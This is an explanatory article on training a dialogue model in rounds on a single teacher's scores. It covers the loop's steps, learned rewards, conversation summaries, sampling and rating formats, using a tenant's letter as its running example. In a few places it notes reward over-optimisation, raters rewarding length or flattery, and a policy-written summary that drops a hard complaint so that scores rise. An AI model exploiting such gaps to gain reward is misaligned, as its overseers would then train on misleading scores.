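# Training dialogue models in rounds on a human teacher's scores: how reliable the scores are and how stable the reward is

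## The training loop and its assumptions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using people's judgements of its output. The model produces text, people judge how good it is, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the model more often produces the kind of text they liked. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as whether a reply is tactful or a story is good.

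In one version of the method, a single person, the teacher, talks with a dialogue model and scores its replies, and the model is trained on those scores in rounds. (People in annotation studies who only score replies are called raters.) No published study appears to report this whole procedure with a human teacher, so the loop described here is a composite, and the evidence on it comes from groups that each studied some of its parts.

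### One conversation through six steps

Suppose a tenant whose boiler has been out for nine days asks the model for a letter to her landlord. The first draft threatens court action, so she asks for something shorter and friendlier. The second cites a legal deadline for repairs that she cannot find anywhere, so she tells the model to leave out any law it is not sure of. She finds the third draft acceptable.

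1. The conversation itself takes in the current model and the teacher's request. A transcript comes out, with three drafts and two complaints.
2. A person or a language model condenses the transcript into a summary of a few lines: boiler out nine days, short and polite, no doubtful legal claims.
3. The summary goes in and one or more prompts come out. A prompt is the text the model has in front of it when it replies. One prompt might repeat the tenant's request with her preferences attached, and another might ask for a letter to a phone company, to see if the preferences carry over.
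4. The model takes each prompt and produces several responses, say four letters. It can do so because it holds no single fixed answer: it assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws from that distribution. Seen this way the model is a policy, and a response is one draw from it.
5. The teacher reads the four letters and returns a score for each. A score can be a number, a place in a ranking or a choice of the best. Here she gives 8, 5, 5 and 2 out of ten.
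6. The prompts, responses and scores enter the update, and a new set of weights leaves it. A policy-gradient algorithm compares each score with a baseline, here the average of 5, and makes the letter with the 8 more likely and the letter with the 2 less likely.

One pass through all of this is a round. The next conversation starts with the new policy.

Scores are most useful when they rate what the model currently writes. Such data is called "on-policy". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes a strict meaning of the term from a loose one. In the strict sense, the data for each weight update must come from the most recent version of the policy. People who collect human judgements usually mean only that the responses come from the current family of models. The difference matters because people score slowly. If the tenant spends a day scoring 400 letters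 and the algorithm then makes twenty updates from them, only the first update is on-policy in the strict sense.

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) studied this delay with simulated teachers in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*. They varied how many dialogues the model completed before each update and found that performance hardly depended on that number. But their model chose short answers from a fixed set and the reward was either 1 or 0, so the result may not carry over to a policy that writes whole letters.

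### Where the reward comes from

The reward is the number that the update algorithm uses. With direct scoring, the reward is the teacher's score. With a learned reward, the teacher scores a sample of responses, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the algorithm uses its predictions as the reward for as many responses as the training needs.

Direct scoring is simple, and one person can manage it when replies are very short. *Mr . Classic*, an undated post by a hobbyist with a tiny home-made chatbot, proposes that a person read five replies and press a key for the best one, which gets a positive push while the other four get a negative one. The post estimates that 5,000 choices would take about 90 minutes at one second each. That pace is plausible only because the chatbot's replies are about a sentence long, and the post reports no results.

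Longer responses take a human teacher more time to score. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried both designs in two settings, with a strong language model in place of the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 graded 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for AI alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 graded responses. At five minutes per story, a human teacher would need about four years of full-time work to read and score that many.

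Ye and Benton then let the small model grade itself with the expert's instructions. This recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans before the scores the expert gave it began to fall. When they instead retrained the small grader at intervals on new gradings from the expert, including the expert's written reasoning, the policy recovered the full gain with about a third as many expert gradings for stories and a tenth as many for plans.

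So a learned reward can greatly reduce the number of scores needed from an expert, at least when the expert is a language model that does not get tired or bored. That work did not test whether the reduction would be as large with a human teacher. With direct scoring, the policy fell into mode collapse after enough training, producing much the same response over and over, and Ye and Benton had to choose by hand where to stop.

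### From human trainers to model graders

Reinforcement learning was used in dialogue systems well before modern language models. Li and colleagues trace this use to programs from around 2000 that asked users questions to fill in slots, such as a place or a time. The idea of having a person supply the reward took clear form in 2009, when Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER. In this method, a human trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent learns to predict those signals.

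In 2017, Christiano and colleagues switched from approval to comparisons. People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and a model fitted to their choices supplied the reward. This method, called preference-based reinforcement learning, is appealing because people often find it easier to choose between two attempts than to score one. OpenAI researchers applied it to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2022, both OpenAI, with InstructGPT, and Anthropic were using it to turn language models into assistants.

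Machines have since taken over much of the scoring. For mathematics and programming, an answer key or software tests can grade each response, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For other tasks, a language model often does the grading. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF now skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. He adds that the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public, so any claim that human scoring still dominates or has nearly disappeared is a guess.

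According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce preference data for the most popular models, typically in weekly batches, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Companies also pay people to write training prompts and to work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Chat applications collect thumbs up or down, or show users two replies and ask which is better, although some use the answers only to compare models, not to train them.

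Ye and Benton argue for expert scoring in fields where no checker exists and few people can judge well, such as alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy. Training in rounds on a teacher's scores makes most sense in these fields. Where a test suite can check the answers, a teacher's scores would be slower and probably worse.

### How much of the loop anyone has run

Anthropic's 2022 work is similar in how it uses human feedback. Lambert reproduces its interface, in which a worker talks with the model and picks the better of two replies. Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices, used it to train the policy, and repeated the process with fresh data. But the choices came from many workers, so the learned reward reflects a group rather than one teacher. There was also no summary step, and the model was prompted with the conversation so far.

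*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best match for the steps between conversation and sampling. Jin and colleagues condensed each user's past conversations into a short description of that person's preferences, attached it to the user's requests and sampled 64 responses to each. A ready-made reward model picked the best and worst of the 64, and they trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a policy gradient. The resulting model did well, with a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following. However, no user scored the training responses. The conversations were logs of people talking to ChatGPT, and Jin and colleagues had a different model rewrite the assistant's side, so the complaints in the data are about replies that the model in training never gave.

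*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a policy gradient to learn from live conversation. After each reply, a judge model reads the user's next message and votes several times on whether the reply was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes the reward. A user who repeats the question, for instance, probably did not like the answer. The system adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions, but the users were simulated, and the reward came from a model's interpretation of their reactions rather than from scores that people gave deliberately.

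Li and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to ask questions about films and comment on 10,000 of the model's answers. A model trained only on the 1,000 starting examples answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 44% for one that also learned from both comments and rewards. But the numerical rewards came from an answer key, and there was only one batch of feedback. Li and colleagues ran repeated rounds only in the simulator. On one set of tasks there, a method that imitated rewarded answers climbed steadily from 74% to 98% over six rounds. Another, which learned by predicting the teacher's comments, reached 100% in the third round, fell to 30%, recovered and then fell again, because once the model was nearly always right it received too few negative comments to learn from. The simulated teacher was scripted and never marked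 a wrong answer as right, so a loop can become unstable even when the teacher's judgement is not at fault.

Two further projects involved real users over several rounds. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) alternates between deployment, when users directly score an agent that follows their instructions, and training, which converts this feedback straight into reward. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes three rounds with six versions of a system that plays a game with human partners, and three more with the best version. In both, the policy chooses actions in a task, and no teacher compares several written replies to one prompt.

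### What the loop takes for granted

The prompt has to keep what mattered in the conversation. If the summary of the boiler exchange records "short and polite" but omits the complaint about invented law, the sampled letters may cite another made-up deadline. A teacher who reads quickly could give one of them an 8, and the training would then not reflect her main complaint.

The teacher would also have to give the same letter the same score on another day. People fall short of this self-consistency, by more on some tasks than on others. Even the language model that graded stories for Ye and Benton varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when it marked the same work again. Random errors average out over many scores, but a teacher usually scores each response once. If two stories differ in quality by 3 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4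 to 5 points, a single pair of scores will put the stories in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Averaging only helps if the errors are unrelated to the features of the response, and often they are related. According to Lambert, human judges tend to favour longer answers and certain kinds of formatting, give too much weight to how a reply begins, and like to hear their own views repeated. Suppose the tenant adds half a point for each extra paragraph without noticing. More scores from her would only measure that bonus more precisely, and since the bonus is part of the reward, the policy would learn to write longer letters.

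Using a learned reward also assumes that the reward model stays accurate after the policy changes. The reward model was trained on letters from earlier rounds. By round four the letters may look quite different, so its predictions have to extrapolate from the earlier ones. When Ye and Benton left the small grader unchanged, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred training steps, an example of over-optimisation.

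Finally, the teacher's standards must not change. Over weeks of talking with the model, she may get used to its style, learn to ask for what it does well, or start to believe its claims. Her scores can then rise even though the letters are no better. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* says this kind of adaptation may explain part of the improvement it reports, and the experiment included a later redeployment of the original policy for comparison. The teacher in this loop also both writes the prompts and judges the replies. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the same person should do both, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

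## From conversation to training prompts

The tenant's exchange about her boiler fits on a page, but an afternoon's work with a model can run to tens of thousands of words. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Larger windows only partly solve the problem. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompactionRL* that larger windows take a lot of compute, and that models still use long inputs less well than short ones. Training takes even more compute because the algorithm processes the same text once to sample responses and again to update the weights.

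The teacher also rarely scores every turn of a long conversation. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on conversations that had one reward each, and gave every turn equal credit for it. If the tenant gave her whole conversation a 7 because she liked the last letter, this method would also reinforce the draft that threatened court action. Over thousands of conversations, the good turns should stand out because they occur more often in conversations that end well, but one teacher will not produce that many. Turning her conversation into separate prompts lets her score single replies instead.

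### Memory and description

A summary placed before the next turn can serve as the model's memory of an ongoing conversation. *Towards Adaptive Context Management for Intelligent Conversational Question Answering* (2025) describes a system that keeps recent turns word for word, summarises older ones and reduces the oldest to a list of key names and terms. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) uses summaries of at most 250 tokens (words or parts of words). Each summary is supposed to include the client's problem and its status, names, identity checks, exact dates and amounts, promises and deadlines, and the point the conversation has reached. The model needs these details because its next reply could depend on any of them.

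A short memory can work better than a full record. *ERA* (2025) tested this on embodied agents, models that carry out physical tasks step by step. The model's own summaries raised success rates by 8–10%. One step of history with a summary worked better than three to five steps without one, probably because the extra detail was distracting.

A summary can also describe a situation from which someone writes new prompts. Since the conversation is over by then, the summary needs to capture what it revealed about the teacher's wishes. Jin and colleagues attached short user descriptions of this kind to requests. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) sets a stricter test for such descriptions. One model reads a person's answers to a series of questions and summarises what the person knows, and another predicts the person's answers from the summary alone. The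 first model is rewarded for the accuracy of these predictions.

The training loop needs both uses. A prompt that continues the boiler conversation has to include the nine days and the landlord's name. For a letter to the phone company, the tenant's preferences are enough.

### Building the prompts

The prompt writer, usually a language model with written instructions, first chooses the point where the policy should reply. In the boiler conversation, a good choice is just after the complaint about the legal deadline, because the second draft had failed there. The prompt writer must then remove everything after that point. If the prompt contained the third draft, which the tenant accepted, the policy could copy it and get a high score without learning anything.

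The last turn or two before the cut can stay as they are, and the summary replaces the earlier turns. It helps to keep the facts of the case separate from the tenant's preferences, since the prompt writer will want to change the facts and keep the preferences. Recording who said what also helps. If the summary contains "the deadline is fourteen days" instead of "the draft cited a fourteen-day deadline", the policy is likely to treat the deadline as fact and put it in its letter.

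Each variant, such as the letter to the phone company, involves a guess about how far a preference extends. The tenant may want to be friendly to a landlord she has to deal with for another year but see no reason to be friendly to a phone company. If the prompt asks for a friendly letter anyway, she may give low scores to letters that did exactly what the prompt asked.

The teacher should read the prompts before the policy answers them. Reading a short prompt takes a few seconds, and a wrong line affects every response the policy samples for that prompt.

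### When a summary makes the teacher look inconsistent

Suppose the tenant has two such conversations in different winters. In the first, she has found the legal deadline on the council's website and wants it in the letter, but in the second she can't find it. Both conversations get the same summary: boiler out nine days, short and polite letter to the landlord. The policy writes the same letter for both, with the deadline in it. That letter deserves 80 out of 100 in the first conversation and 40 in the second. To anyone who looks only at the training data, the teacher will seem to have scored the same letter inconsistently for the same prompt.

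A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates the teacher's inconsistency from the effect of the summary. Take a fixed response, and let r be its score, h the full history of the conversation and s the summary. If the teacher judges from the full history, then

Var(r|s) = E[Var(r|h)|s] + Var(E[r|h]|s)

Var(r|s) is the spread of scores in the training data for this response and this summary. E[Var(r|h)|s] is the teacher's inconsistency, meaning how much her score would vary if she judged the response again after the same conversation, averaged over the conversations that share the summary. Var(E[r|h]|s) is the spread of her average scores across those conversations.

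If the two conversations are equally common and the teacher is perfectly consistent, the mean score is 60 and each score is 20 points away from it, so the variance is 400 and the standard deviation is 20. If she instead has a random error of 5 points, similar to that of the language model that graded stories for Ye and Benton, the variance rises to 425 and the standard deviation to only 20.6. The summary still causes 94% of the variance, so a more careful teacher would hardly reduce it.

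More scores would not help either, because the average of 60 is wrong for both conversations. Since the policy receives only the summary, it can do no better than the letter with the highest average score. A vaguer letter that deserves 65 in both cases would beat the one that averages 60, even though the tenant who had found the deadline could have had a letter worth 80. Losing details from the summary therefore pushes the policy towards letters that are merely acceptable, even where an excellent one was possible.

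The baseline cancels some of this error. If the teacher scores all four letters after the same conversation, a missing detail that shifts every score equally makes no difference. The deadline does more harm because it changes which letter is best.

To find out whether the teacher or the summary is at fault, the teacher can score the same letter again with the same transcript in front of her. If she gives it 80 both times, her judgement is consistent and the summary has lost something.

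This check fails if the teacher sees only the summary. She can't tell which conversation the letter belongs to, so she might give 60 every time, or assume that the deadline is real and always give 80. Her scores would then have no spread and look like excellent data, but a constant 60 is off by 20 points in every conversation, and a constant 80 is off by 40 points in half of them. A teacher who took part in the conversation can also use her memory of it, but if she scores the letters two weeks later, she too may be relying mostly on the summary.

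Summaries can save reading time. *Context Does Matter* (2024) tested whether crowdworkers given summaries could judge the relevance and usefulness of replies about as accurately as workers given the whole dialogue. But if a summary leaves out a detail, workers who rely on it could agree perfectly and all miss that detail. For at least a sample of the prompts, the teacher should score with the full transcript open.

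### How often summaries go wrong

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, studied material very close to what the loop would use. They had Llama-3.3-70B summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Experienced annotators found at least one hallucination, such as an invented detail or a changed meaning, in 70.3% of the summaries, and at least one skipped turn in 29.7%. The skipped turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation, where the tenant's complaint about the deadline would be. The annotators also found that 20.8% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact.

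The annotators were strict, and a given kind of error usually affected only one sentence of a summary. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead counted individual facts, testing 28 models on 1,800 conversations. GPT-5's summaries were the most complete, with 81.7% of the key facts, and the conversations supported 96.4% of what it wrote. GPT-4o was about as accurate, at 96.3%, but included only 59.6% of the key facts. Most models were least accurate on everyday chat, which is probably the closest match to a teacher's informal conversation with a model.

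The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. The summaries Zhou and colleagues checked averaged about 22 facts each. If each fact has a 3.6% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 55% of summaries will contain at least one error.

Models that reason at length before answering left out less but made up slightly more. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B included 68.9% of the key facts and was 93.9% accurate, while the ordinary version included 59.8% and was 95.3% accurate. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But Gemini 3 Pro and four of the researchers chose the key facts, and they might well have passed over a detail like a tenant's objection to one sentence in a draft.

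A second language model can check the summaries, but with limited accuracy. Ramnath and colleagues tried four models as checkers. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 68% balanced accuracy at telling whether a summary contained a hallucination, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 was good at detecting skipped turns (83%) but poor at detecting changed meanings (55%). It would probably detect that the tenant's complaint was missing, but it could easily miss a change from "leave out any law you are not sure of" to "leave out the law".

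### Training the summariser

People can train a summariser much as they train a dialogue model. Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, hired two annotators to read 1,000 everyday dialogues, highlight what a summary should include, and compare pairs of summaries on qualities such as accuracy and coverage. The reward combined a summary's similarity to the highlights with the output of a model trained to predict the annotators' comparisons. After policy-gradient training, people preferred the new summaries to the original model's 82% of the time.

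This worked even though the feedback was noisy. In a test on 150 pairs, annotator agreement was 0.34 to 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model of their preferences matched human choices only 69.8% of the time. The annotation took about 80 hours and cost about $2,000. The original model was weak by current standards, so the same effort would probably bring a smaller improvement today. The highlighting would still be useful in the loop. The tenant could take a second or two to mark her sentence about doubtful laws as one the summariser must keep.

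Other methods reward summaries without human judgments. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of the original history and rewards a summary according to how well another model can fill them in. This favours summaries that preserve a lot of information, whether or not the teacher cares about it. *CoMem* (2026) comes closer to what the loop needs. It rewards a summary when an agent that reads it acts as it should given the full history, and calls such a summary a set of "sufficient statistics". In the loop, a summary would be sufficient if every conversation with that summary led to the same expected score for any given response, so that Var(E[r|h]|s) was zero. One could test for this by training one model to predict the teacher's scores from transcripts and another from summaries, then comparing their errors.

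The policy can also write its own summaries, as in the coding agents that Li, Hou and colleagues trained. When the context window is nearly full, the agent summarises its work and continues from its instructions, the summary and the last two turns. The quality of the summary affects how well the agent does. With the agent unchanged, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of a set of software tasks using its own summaries, 49.0% using those of one other model and 55.5% using those of a better one. Li, Hou and colleagues then trained the model on coding and summarising together, rewarding both according to whether the final code was correct. GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 50.5% to 56.0%, although some of that gain must come from better coding.

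Li, Hou and colleagues could rely on this reward because software tests run the code and don't use the summary. A human teacher is easier to mislead. If the policy's summary leaves out a complaint that is hard to satisfy, and the tenant scores the letters from the summary alone, the letters will get higher scores and training will reinforce the omission. Nobody seems to have tested for this with a human teacher, but showing the tenant the transcript should reduce the risk, since she could then mark down letters that ignore the complaint.

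### Conversations that the new policy would not have had

Even an accurate summary goes out of date as the policy changes. The boiler conversation became an argument because the first draft threatened court action. By round four, the policy may write a polite first draft, and that argument would no longer happen. Prompts based on it would then teach the policy to recover from a mistake it no longer makes, and would not cover the new situations its polite drafts lead to. This mismatch between training data and later use is called covariate shift.

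Strictly on-policy training would need fresh conversations after every update. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this by training only on stored conversations, but their algorithm maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. That bound equals the expected reward only for the policy that produced the data.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, measured how much old histories cost. In their method, REFUEL, the current policy has a conversation of up to five turns with a user. The algorithm then goes back to a randomly chosen turn, samples a different reply and lets the conversation run to the end again. A reward model scores both complete conversations. If the history up to that turn is h, the two replies are y and y′, and the rewards are R and R′, the update looks for a new policy such that

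(1/η) × [ln(P_new(y|h) / P_old(y|h)) − ln(P_new(y′|h) / P_old(y′|h))] ≈ R − R′

Here P_old and P_new are the probabilities of a reply under the old and new policies, and η sets how far the policy moves. The reply that led to the better conversation becomes more likely relative to the other, in proportion to the difference in reward. Because the two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, this difference is, on average, the difference in value between the two replies. Scores for whole conversations therefore provide information about single turns.

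Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. GPT-4 then compared its conversations with those of the untrained 8B model on 500 test prompts. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, histories from the current policy (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
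| 8B, stored histories, same update rule | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Fresh histories raised the win rate by about 2.5 points on average and 4 points by the fifth turn. With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the result for any single turn is weak evidence. But fresh histories also helped when Gao and colleagues trained only the last turn, adding between 2.0 and 3.7 points on average with each of three update rules. The much larger 70B model was still better overall, and the small model overtook it only at turns four and five.

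A second experiment took the user's messages from Anthropic's collection of real conversations. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons, and the method with stored histories won 78.6%. However, the messages were fixed in advance, so a person's complaint could refer to a mistake that the new policy had not made. No human talked with the policy or scored it in either experiment.

A new set of conversations every round would take a lot of the teacher's time. Using short descriptions instead of transcripts partly solves this. A note that the tenant likes short, friendly letters contains nothing from the old drafts, so it should stay usable for longer than a transcript. But a shorter description fits a wider range of conversations, which will make the teacher's scores appear more inconsistent.

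The teacher's side of the conversation also changes. Once every first draft is polite, the tenant has no reason to ask for politeness. The preference then disappears from new summaries even though she still has it, so the prompt writer should carry it over from earlier rounds.

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) released a free fantasy game in which players acted out characters in conversation with a model. Over three rounds and with more than 13,000 players, they retrained the model to imitate the players' lines, without any scores from them, and put it back into the game. Its accuracy at picking a player's real next line from 20 candidates rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then to 87.6%.

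Shuster and colleagues expected people to write better and play longer with better models. They found some evidence for longer play. Training on data from the game raised the share of players who continued to another episode by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of 0.7. A larger model lowered that share by 3.2 points even though it made fewer mistakes, apparently because players found it boring.

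It is unknown whether the players' writing improved from round to round, because the study compared it only with the writing of the paid workers who produced the original training data. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the workers, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often, and they wrote less about farms and harvests. But the workers wrote both sides of their conversations and did it for money, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from talking to a model. Small changes to the game also affected players' behaviour. When Shuster and colleagues gave players more options at the end of an episode, the share who continued rose by 3.3 points with the same model. Redesigning the scoring page between rounds could similarly change a teacher's behaviour, even if the policy stayed the same.

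## Sampling responses and asking for scores

Once the prompt is ready, the policy writes several responses to it, one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before drawing one, the sampler adjusts these probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T. It raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the tenant's letter has reached "I would be", and the policy gives "grateful" a probability of 60%, "happy" 30% and "obliged" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperatures close to zero, the policy nearly always takes the most likely token, so all four letters come out much the same. At high temperatures, odd words appear more often and a letter can become incoherent.

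Developers often also cut off the unlikely tokens. "Top-p" sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used this cut-off and a temperature of 0.8 to draw two responses to each question. Strictly speaking, such responses no longer come from the policy's own distribution, so a policy-gradient algorithm should either sample at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off or use the altered probabilities in its calculations.

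The teacher has to read every response, so each extra one takes more of her time. If the quality of the letters follows a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42. Going from four to eight doubles the reading and improves the best letter by only 0.4 standard deviations. Jin and colleagues could use 64 responses per request because a model did the scoring. A tenant with time to read 40 letters would probably do better with four letters for each of ten prompts than with 40 letters for one prompt, since ten prompts cover more of what she cares about.

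### Which responses are worth comparing

Lambert describes ChatGPT offering him two replies with almost the same content and asking which he preferred. If two of the tenant's letters differ only in "kind regards" and "best wishes", any difference between her scores is mostly error. A polite letter and an insulting one are easy to rank, but her choice gives little information about how friendly a friendly letter should be.

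A simple model of choice shows where the useful pairs lie. Let two letters differ by x in friendliness and be equal otherwise, and let w be the weight the teacher gives to friendliness. She picks the friendlier letter with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The Fisher information, which measures how much one choice reveals about w, is then x²p(1 − p). With w = 1, it comes out as follows:

| Difference in friendliness (x) | Chance that she picks the friendlier letter | Information about w |
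|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

The most informative pair is one where the teacher makes the expected choice about nine times in ten. One such pair gives as much information as 176 pairs of near-identical letters. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the same measure to choose which pairs people should label, and recommends combining moderate differences in reward with responses that vary in many ways. A common alternative, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is to pick the pairs where the reward model's prediction of the winner is least certain. Used alone, that rule can give the teacher many pairs of near-duplicates, because the reward model can't tell them apart either.

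Real letters differ in several ways at once. If the teacher prefers a letter that is shorter, friendlier and free of legal claims, her choice doesn't show which of the three mattered. Two letters that are nearly identical can therefore be useful if someone introduced the one difference deliberately and the teacher has said why it matters.

Researchers disagree about how similar a model's responses are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after accounting for this, and that changes to the prompt reliably make responses more diverse.

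A developer could ask for one formal letter, one chatty letter and one three-sentence letter. The update must then use the same altered prompts, because the policy might rarely write a three-sentence letter without being asked for one. The need to alter prompts may grow over the rounds if the policy drifts towards mode collapse, as Ye and Benton's did.

Language models can also help find the hard pairs in advance. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three model judges voted on pairs of corrected sentences, and four people then judged 100 of those pairs. The people agreed with each other less on pairs where the models had split two to one. When the people reached a consensus, the models' majority matched it 77.4% of the time if the models were unanimous and 57.9% of the time if they were split. A teacher's time is probably best spent on the split pairs, where the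 models do little better than chance, but her choices on those pairs will also be less reliable.

### What each kind of score records

The tenant's scores of 8, 5, 5 and 2 show how she ranks the letters, how far apart they are and how good she thinks they are overall. If all four letters contain an invented deadline, she can give them all low scores. Scoring takes little time once she has read the letters. However, her use of the scale can shift, so a letter she scores 7 on Monday might get a 6 on Friday. The baseline removes the shift when it affects all four letters for a prompt equally, which is a good reason to score them in one sitting.

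Raters are least sure about the middle of the scale. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people who compared original scientific texts with a model's rewrites said they were less confident about the intermediate ratings. Describing each point on the scale can help. For instance, a completeness scale in *Play Favorites* (2025) defines "generally yes" as including most of the necessary information.

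A choice between two letters carries at most one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the winner is, and as Lambert points out, the winner may only be the less wrong of two bad answers. Some developers therefore offer five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight options and no tie, although the reward model was still given only the winner. Without a tie, a teacher who finds two letters equally good has to guess, and her guess is recorded as a preference. She may also favour whichever letter she reads first. Showing the letters in random order stops this bias from consistently helping one kind of letter, but it still affects individual choices.

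A ranking of four letters contains the results of six pairwise choices, but these are not independent. If the tenant misreads one letter, up to three of them can be wrong. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one letter is than another, and unless she can record ties, it puts one of the two letters she thinks are equal above the other. She also has to keep all four in mind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed their raters only two responses at a time because they expected five to be tiring, but still asked for a number for each response. An earlier study, RankME, found that raters agreed best when they saw several outputs together and gave each its own rating. The tenant could rate her letters this way.

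With a rubric, the teacher scores each criterion separately, such as tone, length and doubtful legal claims. This shows what was wrong with a letter but takes longer. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair for a checklist of errors and £0.30 for overall scores. Their raters also struggled to keep the criteria apart. When shown a response written for a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts independently of the prompt. A checklist also influences the overall score, since people who had just looked for particular errors gave scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list.

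A written comment can contain anything the teacher noticed, including problems that no rubric covered. It can also add little time. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two long responses and choose the better one. When they also highlighted the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, the average rose to 455 seconds, only 9% more, because they spent most of the time reading. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers took 129 seconds per text to mark errors, at a cost of about $500 per 1,000 texts.

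Comments leave things out. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators rarely highlighted the same passages, probably because nobody had asked them to mark everything. If the tenant doesn't mention a sentence, she may have liked it or not noticed it. A comment also needs further processing before it can be used in an update, whereas a number can be used directly. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, recommends asking for reasons alongside rankings to reduce bias.

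### The same 720 conversations, scored both ways

Developers often ask people to choose between replies rather than score them, because they believe people agree more on choices. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats this view and attributes the higher agreement to the task being simpler. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested it on 720 instances from Anthropic's dialogue data, each with a conversation and two possible replies. Half were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one task, 33 graduate students rated single replies from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between the two replies, with "neither" as an option, and said whether the better one was a little or much better. Two students judged each instance, and the same students did both tasks at different times.

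Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for choices with their strength. They also converted the ratings into choices by checking which reply had the higher number:

| Agreement between two students on the better reply | From single ratings | From direct choices |
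|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format is clearly better. Direct choices produced more identical answers but also more outright contradictions. About 20% of the direct choices were "neither", so without that option students would have had to guess about a fifth of the time. The students chose the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they had also rated the first replies slightly higher individually, so the order probably didn't cause the difference.

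The same student also often gave different answers in the two formats. Students' direct choices matched the choices implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the tasks may measure different things. The students never repeated the same task, so part of the mismatch could also be ordinary inconsistency from one day to another.

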